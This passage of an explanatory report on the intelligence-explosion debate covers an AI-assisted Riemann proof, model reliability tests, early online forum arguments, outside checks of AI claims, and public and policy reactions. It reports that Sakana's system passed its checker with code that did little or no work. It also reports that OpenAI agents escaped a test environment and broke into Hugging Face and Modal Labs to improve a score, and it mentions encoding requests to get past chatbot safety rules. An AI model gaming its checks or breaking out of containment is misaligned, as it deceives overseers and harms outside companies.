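The next day, the Lean community and the community behind Mathlib, Lean's main library of mathematics, certified that the proof was correct in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). They had checked that the formal statement matches what mathematicians mean by the Riemann hypothesis, that the code compiles and proves exactly that statement, and that several independent checking programs accept it. The number theorist Michael Rubinstein ran his own checks and reports in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized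 Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) that all 175,187 files passed and that the main theorems rely only on Lean's three standard axioms.

Alpöge credits Claude with a crucial suggestion late in the argument, but he did a lot of the work himself. He guided Claude for months, and according to MoveTheNeedle.news' *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (2026), he steered the search from a simpler setting to one where two ideas might work together. This proof alone therefore doesn't show what a language model can discover without an expert. Other results from 2026 are better evidence. In October OpenAI released 377 mathematical results, most of which came from a single prompt. Anthropic also describes an earlier attempt at the Riemann hypothesis in which Claude failed but produced a different new result. Two Anthropic mathematicians had to study Claude's work to understand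 it.

Claude's proof settled a question after 167 years, which makes it new knowledge by any ordinary standard. A defender of the parrot description could say that Claude only recombined existing mathematics, and one number theorist said the proof draws on most of the number theory of the last 50 years, but mathematicians also build on earlier work.

The proof doesn't show that Claude understands it, and people don't fully understand it yet either. Rubinstein's draft explanation is 265 pages long and still relies on thirteen statements that it doesn't prove. The checking programs can establish that each step follows from earlier ones without understanding number theory, so a system can help to establish a theorem even if it understands nothing.

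### Easy questions, asked repeatedly

The same generation of models still makes mistakes on questions that take most people about a minute to answer. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models on 544 such questions, arranged in 136 groups of four. The questions within a group differ only in details such as names or layout. One question shows a picture of coffee mugs and asks how many of the mugs in front have no steam rising from them.

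The researchers, who work at Google, measured how often a model answered correctly on one try and how often it got every answer right when it answered all four versions of a question four times each. The five best models scored 96 to 98 percent on the first measure but averaged 85.8 percent on the second. The table gives the results for four of the 18 models.

| Model | One try | All sixteen tries | All sixteen, mathematical and symbolic questions | All sixteen, vision questions |
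|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 97.8% | 92.4% | 98.3% | 90.2% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 96.8% | 85.8% | 97.5% | 77.3% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 93.4% | 73.7% | 83.3% | 62.4% |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 83.6% | 41.6% | 70.3% | 26.1% |

About 73 percent of the wrong answers came from misreading an image, most often by misjudging a position or miscounting objects. Only 8 percent were the kind of mistake the word "parrot" suggests, such as giving the textbook answer to a famous riddle even though its key condition had changed. These shares are approximate because another language model classified the mistakes. Letting a model reason for longer helped much more with symbols than with pictures. Longer reasoning raised the sixteen-try score of Google's Gemini 4 Carbon from 55 to 97.5 percent on mathematical and symbolic questions, but only from 67 to 70 percent on vision questions.

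Individual volunteers working without tools also missed some of these questions, answering 91 percent of the original versions correctly. The best models did better on one try. Nobody tested whether a person could get all sixteen right. In the larger set from which Kelly and colleagues chose the final questions, people did best on vision and worst on mathematical and symbolic questions, while the models did the reverse.

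Kelly and colleagues kept only questions that at least one model had already gotten wrong, so the exam exaggerates how often models fail at everyday tasks. *HumanSightBench* (2026) is a useful check because it was designed to establish, independently of how models performed, that people could solve its 2,876 visual questions. It also found consistent weaknesses in the models.

Claude could prove the Riemann hypothesis despite this uneven reliability because Lean checked its work. Small error rates add up over a long task. An agent that gets each step right 98 percent of the time and never notices a mistake will complete a 50-step task correctly only about 36 percent of the time (0.98⁵⁰). If each of 17 million lines had a 99.99 percent chance of being right and nothing caught the errors, the chance of a flawless proof would be practically zero. Lean rejects invalid steps, so Claude could keep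 trying until each step was valid. AI research has checks too, since researchers can test whether a new training method improves a model, but these checks are slower and less certain than Lean's.

### Stochastic flocks

In *Stochastic Flocks and the Critical Problem of 'Useful' AI*, Salvaggio (February 2026) revised the parrot description for agent systems. He argues that an agent system stacks several parrots whose outputs interact, forming a "stochastic flock." For example, one model may write code while others test or rewrite it. He accepts that this has made the systems better at complex tasks and reduced some reliability problems.

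Salvaggio worries that mistakes in a flock are harder to trace than a false sentence from a chatbot. He imagines a household finance program that works for the single man who made it but causes overdraft fees for a single mother, because one of his circumstances is fixed in the code. A government office could use such software to decide who gets benefits, and wrongly turn someone down before anyone noticed the error. Salvaggio concludes that people should distrust generated code until someone has verified it. The Riemann proof supports this, since mathematicians trusted it only after checking it. But it also shows that a flock with a good enough checker can be extremely reliable.

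Salvaggio later moved away from the parrot wording for agents, partly because he found that many people stop listening when they hear it. Bender objected to his article's opening statement that AI technology is advancing. She asked which systems he meant and how he was measuring progress, given the state of AI evaluations. Salvaggio replied on his blog that he meant language models, and that they had become more useful to the people using them. Computer-checked proofs are now a stronger answer to her question, at least for mathematics.

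### A description that forbids nothing

If "stochastic parrots" is a description rather than a hypothesis, as Bender answers, the Riemann proof doesn't refute it. But a description that fits anything a model might do doesn't help anyone predict what it will do next. A pocket calculator, for example, has no idea what numbers are, but knowing that doesn't help anyone predict which sums it will get wrong.

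Many people treat the phrase as a prediction. The writer Dan Kagan-Kans complained in 2025 that much of the intellectual left thought it settled what AI can do now and in the future. Salvaggio replied that serious critics had never based their arguments on AI being useless. His reply is true of the arguments about labor, bias and accountability, but less so of Bender and Koller's 2020 prediction.

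The parrot description can still be useful for other purposes. Ray and Guest (2026), in *Contra Literacy-Laundering*, reject both the use of the metaphor to dismiss AI and the view that better models make the criticism obsolete. They ask what kind of work language models do and who is harmed by it, rather than whether the models work. They want to use the metaphor to identify what people lose when they hand over their thinking. These questions would matter even if AI progress stopped, and would become more urgent if it sped up.

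### What the forecast needs

Chalmers's reply to Searle, that only behavior matters, also applies to AI research. If a system proposes an experiment that leads to a better model, the experiment is just as useful whether or not the system understood it. So even if Bender and Koller are entirely right about meaning, that wouldn't make an explosion less likely.

Their argument would affect the forecast only if a lack of understanding made models fail at some essential part of research. The failures in *Humanity's First Exam* are mostly visual. These are a serious problem for a robot but a smaller one for AI research, which is mostly text, code and numbers. Critics more often point to judgment about which experiments are worth running. But in *TasteVal*, Claude Opus 5.5 outperformed human experts at choosing experiments, though only on eight small tasks. Critics who expect a lack of understanding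 to hold back AI research now have to show that this advantage disappears in larger, more expensive experiments.

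## How online communities argue over and check the claims

Since the 1990s, much of the argument about an intelligence explosion has taken place on mailing lists, blogs and forums. The most important early one was the Extropians list, which started in 1991 for people who hoped technology would greatly extend human life and intelligence. Its best-known members included Marvin Minsky, Ray Kurzweil, Nick Bostrom and Robin Hanson, according to a Wikipedia list quoted in *An interactive version of the extropians mailing list*. *AI Risk & Opportunity* credits the list with many ideas that Bostrom, Eliezer Yudkowsky and others later developed in print. Subscribers had agreed to keep the earliest discussions private, and the surviving public archive starts in 1996.

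### Yudkowsky's doubling argument

In November 1996 Yudkowsky, then 17, told the list that smarter beings could invent still smarter ones, so "everything goes to infinity." Hanson replied that the outcome depended on how fast each further improvement got harder. If the difficulty rose quickly enough, each improvement would take longer than the last, and nobody knew enough to rule that out. Researchers now ask the same question when they estimate r.

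Yudkowsky (1996) answered on 16 November with an argument about hardware. He wrote that computer power doubles every two years, so once computers do the research, it will double every two "subjective" years, as the researchers experience them. Each doubling then takes half as long as the last, and the times add up to four years, as in the series Ray Solomonoff had published in 1985.

The argument assumes that every doubling takes the same amount of researchers' time, no matter how many came before. Hanson had questioned that assumption. Two days later another subscriber, Eugene Leitl (1996), attacked the first premise. He wrote that computer power was no longer doubling steadily, that memory was hardly getting faster, and that bloated software used up the gains, whereas an old home computer of his had started in about a second. Leitl was right that memory would hold computers back, but computing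 power per dollar kept growing for decades.

On the same day, Yudkowsky announced an essay called "Staring into the Singularity." A few months earlier he had read Vernor Vinge's story "True Names" and, as he recalled in *Singularity, Breaker of Dreams*, decided how he would spend the rest of his life. In the announcement, he offered readers an interim meaning of life, which was to reach the singularity as fast as possible.

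By version 1.2.5, which a catalog entry dates to May 2001, the essay opened by asking what happens when computers do the research that makes computers faster. Papworth (2005), in *Eliezer S. Yudkowsky and Singularity*, quotes an opening that repeats the four-year series and gives 2021 as the date when the numbers match. She compared that prediction with a joke forecast that Elvis impersonators would make up a third of the world's population by 2019. In 2021 no machine could do a computer researcher's job, so the series had not begun.

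### Hanson's discussion of Vinge in 1998

Hanson thought that conversations about the singularity ranged too widely to test anything, so he invited 34 people to write up to 1,500 words each on Vinge's version of the idea. Thirteen did, and Vinge replied to them. In September, anyone could join a two-week debate on the Extropians list (Hanson 1998, *Upcoming Vinge Singularity Discussion*).

Bostrom separated three claims that Vinge had combined: that progress would become extremely fast, that superhuman minds would exist, and that nobody could foresee what came next. He doubted the third claim most. He reasoned that people would design the first superintelligent machines, so the designers' values would offer some guide to what the machines did. He also thought that calling the future unknowable discouraged people from thinking about it.

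Max More, a philosopher and leading extropian, had no doubt that human-level AI would arrive, but he did not expect it to lead quickly to anything much smarter, because fast minds would still have to run experiments, wait for the results and work with slower people. Alexander Chislenko, another contributor, argued that people pay most attention to whichever quantity is about to peak, and that they had extrapolated first population, then energy use, then space travel, and now computing power. He had once worked out with his son how soon the boy would be as tall as a giraffe if his height kept doubling every five years.

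Hanson himself argued that people make the easiest improvements first. Computers had made engineers far more capable for decades without speeding up progress in computer chips, because the design work had become harder too. On the list, the programmer Hal Finney replied that computers still did only a tiny part of the world's thinking, so their effect on the pace of progress might not show until they did most of it. This was a fair answer, but nobody could test it in 1998. METR's study of Anthropic is one of the first attempts to measure the effect Finney described.

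In his reply, Vinge reduced his position to two points: superhuman intelligence was plausible if technical progress continued for another few years, and the progress that followed would be harder to understand than any before it. When asked how likely different outcomes were, he ranked a very fast takeoff across many small linked computers first. He thought the next most likely outcome was that there would be no singularity at all, because people would fail to manage the complexity of software.

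Hanson gave up. "O.K. Uncle," he wrote, and complained that Vinge seemed to mean only that "big changes will come when we get superhumans." Yudkowsky had seen the same problem. In an exchange preserved in a post by Hanson (1998), he called Vinge's view correct but too abstract, and said it needed a specific model whose assumptions people could challenge. The discussion did not produce such a model, but it included most of the objections that economists now make, more than 25 years before there were data to test them.

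### Lists that chose their members

Yudkowsky (1999) started a separate list the following April for "Singularitarians," people who wanted to bring the singularity about. He reported complaints that the Extropians had too little discussion of what to do, too few people with the resources to do it, and too many poor posts. The new list required approval to join. He admitted in its charter that the standards were not fair and that he would relax them for "any random millionaire" who was vaguely interested.

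The charter excluded debate about whether the singularity was desirable, along with most philosophy and ethics, so members had to take objections to the goal itself elsewhere. A member who spotted a mistake could post an objection under a special tag, preferably beginning with the name of the logical error. Yudkowsky asked bystanders to make clear who was right, so that whoever was right could stop arguing without seeming to concede. These rules might catch bad reasoning within a plan.

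Another list, SL4, began in February 2000, and Yudkowsky's institute followed in July, according to *Timeline of the rationality community*. SL4 stands for "Shock Level Four," the most startling level on Yudkowsky's scale of future technologies. The announcement of the list's first online chat, *SL4 chat on Sat 5:30PM EST*, described SL4 as a "topic focus" list rather than a "free speech" list, with advanced subjects preferred to "rehashing the basics."

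Yudkowsky had wanted to hasten superintelligence, but within months of founding the institute he began to worry that a very intelligent machine would not automatically be good. *My Recollection of How This All Got Started*, a memoir by a member of SL4, says that subscribers argued at length about whether advanced AI would be dangerous by default. The member came to agree with Yudkowsky that it would be, but others never did. Shane Legg, who later co-founded the AI company DeepMind, also posted on SL4.

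These lists were good places to develop the idea and pass it to people who would act on it. Members were less likely to find out if it was wrong, because people who thought the subject was silly had little reason to join and, on the Singularitarian list, little chance of getting in.

### The 2008 debate

Hanson and Yudkowsky resumed their disagreement in November 2008 on *Overcoming Bias*, a blog they both wrote for. *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013) collects the posts. "Foom" is slang for an AI system improving itself very quickly. The two men agreed that machines could transform the economy but disagreed about whether one project could pull far ahead of everyone else.

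Hanson began with an imaginary company called UberTool. It owns a set of tools that help improve one another, keeps the improvements to itself, and plans to go on until it can dominate most industries. He asked what would persuade an investor that the plan had even a tiny chance of working.

Hanson's real example was Douglas Engelbart, who proposed in 1962 that people could use computers to build better computer tools. Engelbart's team demonstrated the mouse, hypertext and video conferencing in 1968. The team understood the most powerful invention of the century earlier than almost anyone, and was trying to improve its own ability to improve things. But it lost most of its funding in the early 1970s and never came close to taking over anything. Hanson concluded that making useful tools takes thousands of small insights, which usually come from a large community of builders and users.

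Yudkowsky answered that Engelbart's loop was too weak. A better text editor helps with a small part of a programmer's job and leaves the programmer's brain unchanged, whereas an AI system could improve its own thinking. He had compared this with the first nuclear reactor, built in Chicago in 1942. Each splitting atom caused an average of 1.0006 more to split, so the reaction doubled about every two minutes, but at 0.9994 it would have died away. Self-improving AI could cross a similar threshold with little warning, and the first project to cross it might be far ahead before others could copy it.

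Hanson expected many machines to improve together, trading with one another and copying good ideas. He thought the first human-level machines would probably be emulations, computer copies of scanned human brains. He also thought intelligence depended mostly on knowing many things, so he defended Cyc, a project whose staff entered common-sense facts by hand.

Early in the debate, online communities listed conditions that would help or hinder a leader in pulling far ahead of its rivals. Several of these conditions can now be compared with events.

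| Condition | Expected effect on the leader's advantage | What has happened |
|---|---|---|
| Competitors can learn from one another's work | Smaller | Google published the transformer in 2017, and its rivals built language models on it |
| There are many competitors | Smaller lead over second place | GPT-6.2 Astra roughly tied with Claude Fable 5.2 within days |
| Quality depends on a few crucial choices | Larger | OpenAI's scores began to rise faster in 2024, and Anthropic's about a year later |
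| What a competitor makes quickly becomes something it can use (Yudkowsky's addition) | Larger | Leading companies use their own models, some of them unreleased, in their research |

So far Hanson has been closer to the truth about how AI capability would be distributed. Several companies have stayed near the front, and they depend on outside suppliers for chips and power. Yudkowsky was closer about the kind of machine. AI systems came before brain emulations, and they acquired their knowledge through general learning methods rather than facts typed in by hand.

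Yudkowsky and Hanson have each claimed that later evidence supports their side. In 2017 DeepMind's AlphaGo Zero learned the board game Go by playing against itself, without studying human games, and surpassed earlier champion programs within days. Yudkowsky thought this showed how much a simple general design could achieve in one place. Hanson replied that Go was a narrow, well-defined task, and that general ability would still need many tools.

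The leading AI companies now look somewhat like UberTool, since they use their best models to make their researchers more productive. Unlike UberTool, they also sell their models to the public, so competitors have a good idea of what is possible. The main question from 2008 remains open, because no company's self-improvement loop has yet run without people.

### Four claims that outsiders checked

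When a company releases something that forum readers can run or read, they can check its claims as well as argue about them. In the four cases below, people outside the project found a serious fault.

| Claim | Time to the first serious public challenge | What the critics could examine |
|---|---|---|
| Reflection 70B is the best open model (September 2024) | About two days | The model itself |
| Sakana's AI speeds up AI software 10 to 100 times (February 2025) | About a day | The programs it wrote |
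| GPT-5 solved ten open Erdős problems (October 2025) | About a day | The list of problems |
| *AI 2027*'s timeline model (April 2025) | Eleven weeks | The explanation and code |

Matt Shumer, who ran a small startup, announced Reflection 70B as a version of Meta's Llama 3.1 trained to notice and correct its own mistakes. He published scores that rivaled those of the largest companies' models. If the scores had been accurate, they would have supported Yudkowsky's view that a small team with one good idea could overtake everyone. But the testing company Artificial Analysis could not reproduce the scores and found that the released model did worse than ordinary Llama 3.1. Members of the Reddit forum r/LocalLLaMA compared the model's internal numbers with those of Meta's models and concluded that Reflection 70B was based on the older Llama 3.

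Shumer blamed a faulty upload and offered access to a version running on a private server. Users then found signs that this version was passing their questions to Anthropic's Claude. For example, it seemed to delete the word "Claude" from its answers. Shumer apologized within a week. His partner Sahil Chaudhary, who had supplied the training data, denied using Claude. In October he published new scores and said a bug had inflated some of the old ones. The score on a test of competition mathematics fell from 79.7 to 70.8 percent. Forum users had quickly shown that the published model did not perform as advertised, but they could not establish what had been running on the private server.

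The Sakana case bears more directly on an intelligence explosion. Sakana AI, a Tokyo company, built a system that wrote programs for Nvidia chips, and said these programs ran common AI operations 10 to 100 times as fast as standard software. If AI could make AI software that much more efficient, it could greatly speed up its own improvement. Users on X reran the published programs and found that some gave wrong answers. Lucas Beyer, a researcher at OpenAI, reported that one listed as about 150 times faster was three times slower. He said an OpenAI model found the bug in 11 seconds.

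Sakana's checking procedure ran the standard program, then the new one, and compared the results. Some of the new programs did little or no work but passed because the memory assigned to their output still held the correct answer from the first run. One user exposed this by reversing the order, which made the check fail. Sakana admitted that its system had found a way to cheat and apologized. Cindy Wu described this problem in her reply to Patel, noting that a system that improves itself against a score needs one it cannot fake.

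Paul Erdős left hundreds of mathematical problems, and Thomas Bloom of the University of Manchester keeps a website that tracks them. In October 2025 Kevin Weil, an OpenAI vice president, wrote on X that GPT-5 had found solutions to ten previously unsolved Erdős problems. Bloom called this "a dramatic misrepresentation." His site marked a problem as open if he personally did not know of a solution, and GPT-5 had found existing papers that solved the ten problems. Weil deleted his post.

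His colleague Sébastien Bubeck had described an earlier result of the same kind accurately, as an impressive search of the literature. The mistake came from retelling it without that context. People who took the episode as proof that language models could not solve open problems were also wrong, because models solved some within months. Mathematicians now keep a public record of AI's contributions to the Erdős problems, and they note there when somebody later finds an older solution.

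The fourth case took longer because the fault was in an argument. The critic, a physicist who writes under the name titotal, posted a long review on LessWrong in June 2025. One curve in the *AI 2027* model assumed that each doubling in the length of tasks AI could complete would take 10 percent less time than the one before. If the first doubling takes D months, all the later ones together cannot push the total past

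D + 0.9D + 0.81D + … = 10D.

If D is 4.5 months, the curve reaches tasks of infinite length in 45 months, wherever it starts. A system that could only do tasks lasting a thousandth of a second would get there as soon as one that could do an hour's work, so the measured ability of current systems hardly affects the date. titotal also found that a graph the forecasters had shared publicly did not come from their model.

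Eli Lifland, who had worked on the model, answered in detail, accepting some of the criticisms but defending the overall forecast. The group replaced the model that December. AI then progressed faster than most forecasters expected. titotal had shown that the model gave readers little reason to believe its forecast, but had not shown that the forecast was too early.

Four cases cannot show how often forums catch mistakes, because people remember the mistakes that someone found and have no list of the ones everyone missed.

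### The singularity on a Tuesday

On 10 February 2026 the programmer Cam Pedersen published a partly joking calculation, *The Singularity will Occur on a Tuesday*. He was tired of conversations in San Francisco in which some people said the singularity was coming, others called it hype, and "nobody has a number." He took five measures: scores on MMLU, a broad exam for language models; the amount of text a dollar buys; the time between major releases; the share of code written by AI; and the number of research papers about "emergent" behavior, meaning abilities that appear unexpectedly in larger models. To each he fitted a hyperbola,

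x(t) = k / (t_s − t) + c,

which goes to infinity at the date t_s.

If a series is linear, moving the singularity date t_s further into the future always improves the fit, because a hyperbola is almost straight far from its singularity. Pedersen therefore counted a series only if some finite date fitted it best. Only the number of papers about emergence passed this test, and the best-fitting date was a Tuesday in 2034. He concluded that machines were improving at a constant rate, but that people's excitement about them was accelerating.

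AIToolly's *Hacker News Discusses 'The Singularity Will Occur on a Tuesday'* (2026) recorded that the post reached Hacker News, a discussion site popular with programmers, the same day. The next day Pedersen thanked a reader, Connor Shepherd, for pointing out that three of the MMLU scores were wrong. Pedersen corrected them and reran the calculation, but the date stayed the same to the millisecond because those scores had no influence on it.

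The choice of measures is a more important problem. An exam score and a share of code cannot rise above 100 percent, so neither can go to infinity. Pedersen had also taken the logarithm of the amount of text a dollar buys, which turns exponential growth into a straight line. His data on code had only two points. These series could not show that machines were improving at a constant rate, and Epoch AI found strong evidence of acceleration in three of the four capability measures it tested. The count of papers may have risen partly because researchers were publishing more AI papers of every kind. Pedersen acknowledged that his date depended on one series, and he had published enough of his method for readers to see why the date was fragile.

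### Arguing about Bender

In two Hacker News threads from 2026 about Emily Bender's defense of "stochastic parrots," commenters had nothing they could run to test the claims. In the better exchanges, they pressed one another to say what they meant. When one commenter repeated that the phrase was a description and not a hypothesis, another asked how a phrase with no empirical content could help anyone understand a real system. A third wrote that "they do not think" is useful only if thinking is defined so that it predicts some difference in what a system can do.

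Commenters also drew on practical knowledge. One objected that Bender and Koller's octopus only listens to other people's messages, whereas developers train coding agents on the results of the agents' own work on real computers. An octopus trained that way would have spent years taking part in the conversation. Bender's defenders made the good point that she was asking both what such systems can do and whether people should use them.

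Other arguments were flawed, but often nobody checked them. One commenter said users can get around a chatbot's safety rules by writing a request in a simple code, and took this as proof that the model only matches words. But the model has to decode the request before it can carry it out, so the trick shows a weakness in the safety rules and is poor evidence that the model only matches words.

One commenter said that mathematicians who were impressed by language models were really impressed by funding, and called a charity that supports such work a front for investors. Another objected that there was no evidence for this and that news coverage described the charity differently. The first then accused the charity of child abuse, and the two were trading insults before anyone linked to its annual reports, which list who funds each project. They had also disagreed about whether AI mathematics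 relies on repeatedly running a proof checker, which a few published examples could have settled.

In another exchange, people asked which description had better predicted the past five years, "artificial intelligence" or "stochastic parrot." One answered that "stochastic parrot" had easily done better, because AI had not ended office work or produced a "robot god." Someone who judged by AI's results in mathematics could have reached the opposite conclusion. Nobody had agreed in advance which predictions to count, so each side could choose the ones it liked. Forecasting contests avoid this by fixing the question and the deadline first.

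### What forum opinion measures

Researchers have tried to measure what forum users think of AI. For *The public attitude towards ChatGPT on Reddit*, Xu and colleagues (2024) collected 23,733 posts and comments. One program grouped these by topic, and two others labeled each as positive, negative or neutral from its wording. They reported that 61.6 percent of users had a favorable opinion of ChatGPT.

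This figure measures the tone of posts about ChatGPT. It doesn't show what share of the public likes ChatGPT, because people choose whether to join a forum and what to write about, and a few write far more than the rest. Programs that rate tone can also misclassify sarcasm, which is common on Reddit. And tone is a bad guide to beliefs about the speed of progress, because someone who expects an intelligence explosion might write about ChatGPT with delight or horror.

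Votes can also distort how comments are judged. In *Social Influence Bias* (2013), Lev Muchnik, Sinan Aral and Sean Taylor ran an experiment on a news site where readers rate one another's comments. Over five months, they randomly gave some of about 101,000 new comments one fake vote. A fake upvote made the next reader 32 percent more likely to upvote the comment and raised its final score by 25 percent on average. Readers tended to correct fake downvotes. A popular comment on an AI forum may therefore owe part of its score to whoever voted first.

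Anonymity matters less when critics show their work. Readers could add up the series in the *AI 2027* model without knowing titotal's real name. Pseudonyms also let employees and junior researchers criticize powerful people. But anonymity makes personal testimony almost worthless as evidence. In one of the threads on Bender, a commenter claimed to have worked on machine learning at Google when Timnit Gebru left and to have met no colleague who had heard of her, and readers couldn't check either claim.

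The most serious limit on outside checking is that companies keep the relevant data private. Within weeks, LessWrong users proposed other explanations for METR's findings at Anthropic, but they could not decide between them without the evidence the company had removed. The people who exposed Reflection 70B had the model on their own computers, but nobody outside Anthropic can rerun a year of the company's research without Claude to see how much slower it would have been.

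## How the public and governments have responded since 2023

The debate over whether machines will surpass human intelligence moved from online forums into national politics in March 2023, when the Future of Life Institute published a letter asking for a pause in AI development. ChatGPT had been public for less than four months. Yoshua Bengio, Elon Musk and the Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak were among the first to sign, and more than 30,000 people eventually joined them.

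The signers wanted every major developer to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months, in a way outsiders could verify. If the companies did not agree quickly, the signers wanted governments to impose a moratorium. Developers would use the time to write shared safety rules, which independent experts would audit. The signers also asked for lasting measures, including an AI regulator, tracking of large pools of computing power, and liability for harm.

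No leading company announced a pause. Sam Altman said in April that the letter lacked technical detail about what to pause, and Musk announced his own AI company, xAI, in July. Eliezer Yudkowsky had refused to sign because he thought six months was far too short, and had called in *TIME* for an indefinite worldwide shutdown of large training runs.

Politicians reacted more than companies did. In May 2023, Altman told a US Senate committee that the government should license the most powerful models. That autumn, President Biden ordered developers to report training runs of more than 10²⁶ operations, and Britain hosted a summit on AI safety. The letter was only one cause of this reaction, since ChatGPT's popularity would have drawn politicians' attention anyway.

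Donald Trump revoked Biden's order on his first day back in office in January 2025. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* describes how the federal government began opposing states' attempts to regulate advanced AI, and how international meetings turned from safety to investment and adoption. When Jack Clark of Anthropic published an essay in October 2025 urging people to admit that AI could be dangerous, the White House's AI adviser, David Sacks, accused the company of "regulatory capture," or seeking rules that would suit its own business. Axios' *New AI battle* (2025) quotes him as calling this a strategy "based on fear-mongering."

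### The call for a ban on superintelligence

Later that month, the Future of Life Institute published a second appeal, the "Statement on Superintelligence." It calls for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there is "broad scientific consensus" that people can do so safely and controllably, and "strong public buy-in." The website of the conservative organization Turning Point USA reported more than 29,000 signatures. Geoffrey Hinton, Bengio, Wozniak and the businessman Richard Branson signed, as did Steve Bannon, Trump's former strategist, and Susan Rice, a national security adviser to President Obama.

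The 2023 letter named a model and a minimum length of time. The 2025 statement concerns a kind of machine that did not exist, so people could sign it without agreeing on what anyone should stop doing now. One signer wrote in *New Statement Calls For Not Building Superintelligence For Now* (2025) that the ban should last until the risk of everyone dying was very low, though not necessarily zero. But if superintelligence comes from automated AI research, a company might reach it through a series of routine-looking upgrades. Regulators would therefore have to intervene at an earlier stage that they could measure, and the statement doesn't propose one.

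### What people tell pollsters

Most Americans favor slower, safer AI development when pollsters ask, but the size of the majority depends on the question.

| Poll | Sample | Question | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| YouGov, April 2023 | 20,810 US adults | Support or oppose a six-month pause on some kinds of AI development | 69% support, 13% oppose |
| Rethink Priorities, spring 2023 | About 2,400 US adults | Support or oppose a pause on AI research, with a neutral option | 51% support, 25% oppose |
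| Gallup, April–May 2025 | 3,128 US adults | Keep safety rules even if AI develops more slowly, or develop it as fast as possible with fewer rules | 80% for rules, 9% for speed |
| Future of Life Institute, September–October 2025 | 2,000 US adults | How to handle superhuman AI | 64% say not until proven safe and controllable, or never |

The two polls from 2023 asked about nearly the same proposal, yet support differed by 18 percentage points. One likely reason is that Rethink Priorities let respondents say they were neutral, and a fifth did.

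The 64 percent figure combines people who would never allow superhuman AI with people who would allow it once it was proved safe. Few people would choose an option that sounded unsafe, and the institute that paid for the poll was about to publish its call for a ban. Gallup's question is better because it mentions a drawback. But in the same survey, about four in five people also said it was important for the United States to have more advanced AI than other countries. If slowing down would let China take the lead, many of them want two things that conflict, and their answers don't show which they would give up.

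Novaknown's *Trump Made Big Tech's 'Super Intelligence' Pitch Official* (2026) reports that in a poll cited by the journalism institute Poynter, 68 percent backed a bill to slow AI down. Such a bill could mean anything from compulsory testing to a halt in training, so the figure can't be compared directly with the 64 percent of a year earlier. The polls point in the same direction, but they don't show how much people would give up for a slowdown or whether it would decide their vote.

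### Pacing the frontier

In 2026, calls for a way to slow AI down came increasingly from the people building it. In April, Anthropic revealed that its Mythos model could find and exploit security flaws that had gone unnoticed for nearly two decades. In June, the company called for a globally coordinated way to pause AI development. On 21 July, OpenAI disclosed that its agents had escaped from a locked test environment and broken into at least two other companies, Hugging Face and Modal Labs, to get a better score on a cybersecurity test. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said he had felt this breach "viscerally," according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026).

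A week later, more than 1,100 employees of leading AI companies published a statement called "Pacing the Frontier." It says the companies believe they could be close to automating AI research, and that AI might then advance faster than people can understand or control it. The signers ask the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools needed to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development." They don't ask anyone to slow down yet. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, who had talked to many of the signers, told Nolan (2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*) that they wanted the option of a pause rather than a pause itself.

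Anthropic and OpenAI endorsed the statement. Its signers include Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta. *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reproduces a count by the researcher Andrew Trask, who compared the signatures with each company's employee count on LinkedIn. About 10 percent of Anthropic's staff had signed, 3 percent of OpenAI's and 2 percent of Google's AI staff. These shares don't measure how many employees supported the statement, because people who didn't sign may have disagreed, feared for their jobs or never seen it.

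The signers also want different things. Leo Gao of OpenAI compared an intelligence explosion to a runaway nuclear chain reaction and said companies must coordinate to slow down. A colleague who signed as viemccoy opposes stopping and hopes many superintelligences will live alongside people.

The argument for government involvement is that companies face a prisoner's dilemma. Suppose two companies would each prefer that both slow down rather than both race. Each still does better by racing, whatever the other does, so both race and end up with the result they like less. An agreement can solve this only if each side can check that the other is keeping it, which is why the signers want tools for verification. Antitrust law is another obstacle for American companies because it restricts agreements between competitors to limit production.

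AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* defines pacing as moderating when companies develop AI above a specified level of capability. A government could do this by limiting inputs to AI research, such as chips, or by limiting how fast capabilities grow. A limit on chips is easier to check, but it would not by itself stop a software explosion, because better methods get more out of the same chips. A limit on capabilities would also apply to a software explosion, but it depends on reliable measurements, and METR has found that the abilities most relevant to AI research are getting harder to measure.

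The AI Daily Brief's *The AI Industry Asks Government to Slow It Down* (2026) lists several objections from critics of the statement: regulatory capture, virtue signaling, naivety about China, and the oddity of an industry asking Washington to stop work it could stop itself. OpenAI paused some training after the July breach, so a company can stop alone for a while, but doing so for a year while rivals continue is much harder. In *Thoughts on 'Pacing The Frontier'* (2026), the programmer Robert O'Callahan says that every signer he knew was sincere. He suspects that some critics suggest hidden motives because it would be disturbing if the signers meant what they said. His testimony is a reason to doubt that the statement was a marketing exercise, but sincere people can still propose rules that would help their employers.

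Some business leaders fear the proposed remedies for AI's dangers more than the dangers themselves. According to Axios' *AI's manifesto war* (2026), Jensen Huang of the chip company Nvidia and Mark Zuckerberg of Meta worry that concentrated control of AI would weaken America and empower a few gatekeepers. This is a serious objection to any pacing scheme that leaves today's leading companies in charge of the rules. Nvidia also has a commercial interest in the matter, since a slowdown might reduce its chip sales.

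Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute complained that the statement was far too mild. He said that if experts disagreed this badly about whether a bridge would collapse, the authorities would close it immediately. In September, the lead sponsors of the AI safety laws in New York, Illinois and California also went further than the employees had. They asked the companies to negotiate a pacing agreement at once and let third parties verify it, because AI was likely to advance faster than governments could act (Bores, Gounardes and colleagues, 2026, *A Joint Statement of State Legislative Sponsors of Frontier AI Safety Laws*).

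### How the press reported the September warning

On 28 September 2026, Chan and colleagues published their warning about an intelligence explosion, addressing it to heads of government as well as researchers. They wanted auditors inside AI companies, regular reports on how much research the companies had automated, and a way to shut down dangerous experiments. They also suggested "a speed limit on capabilities growth."

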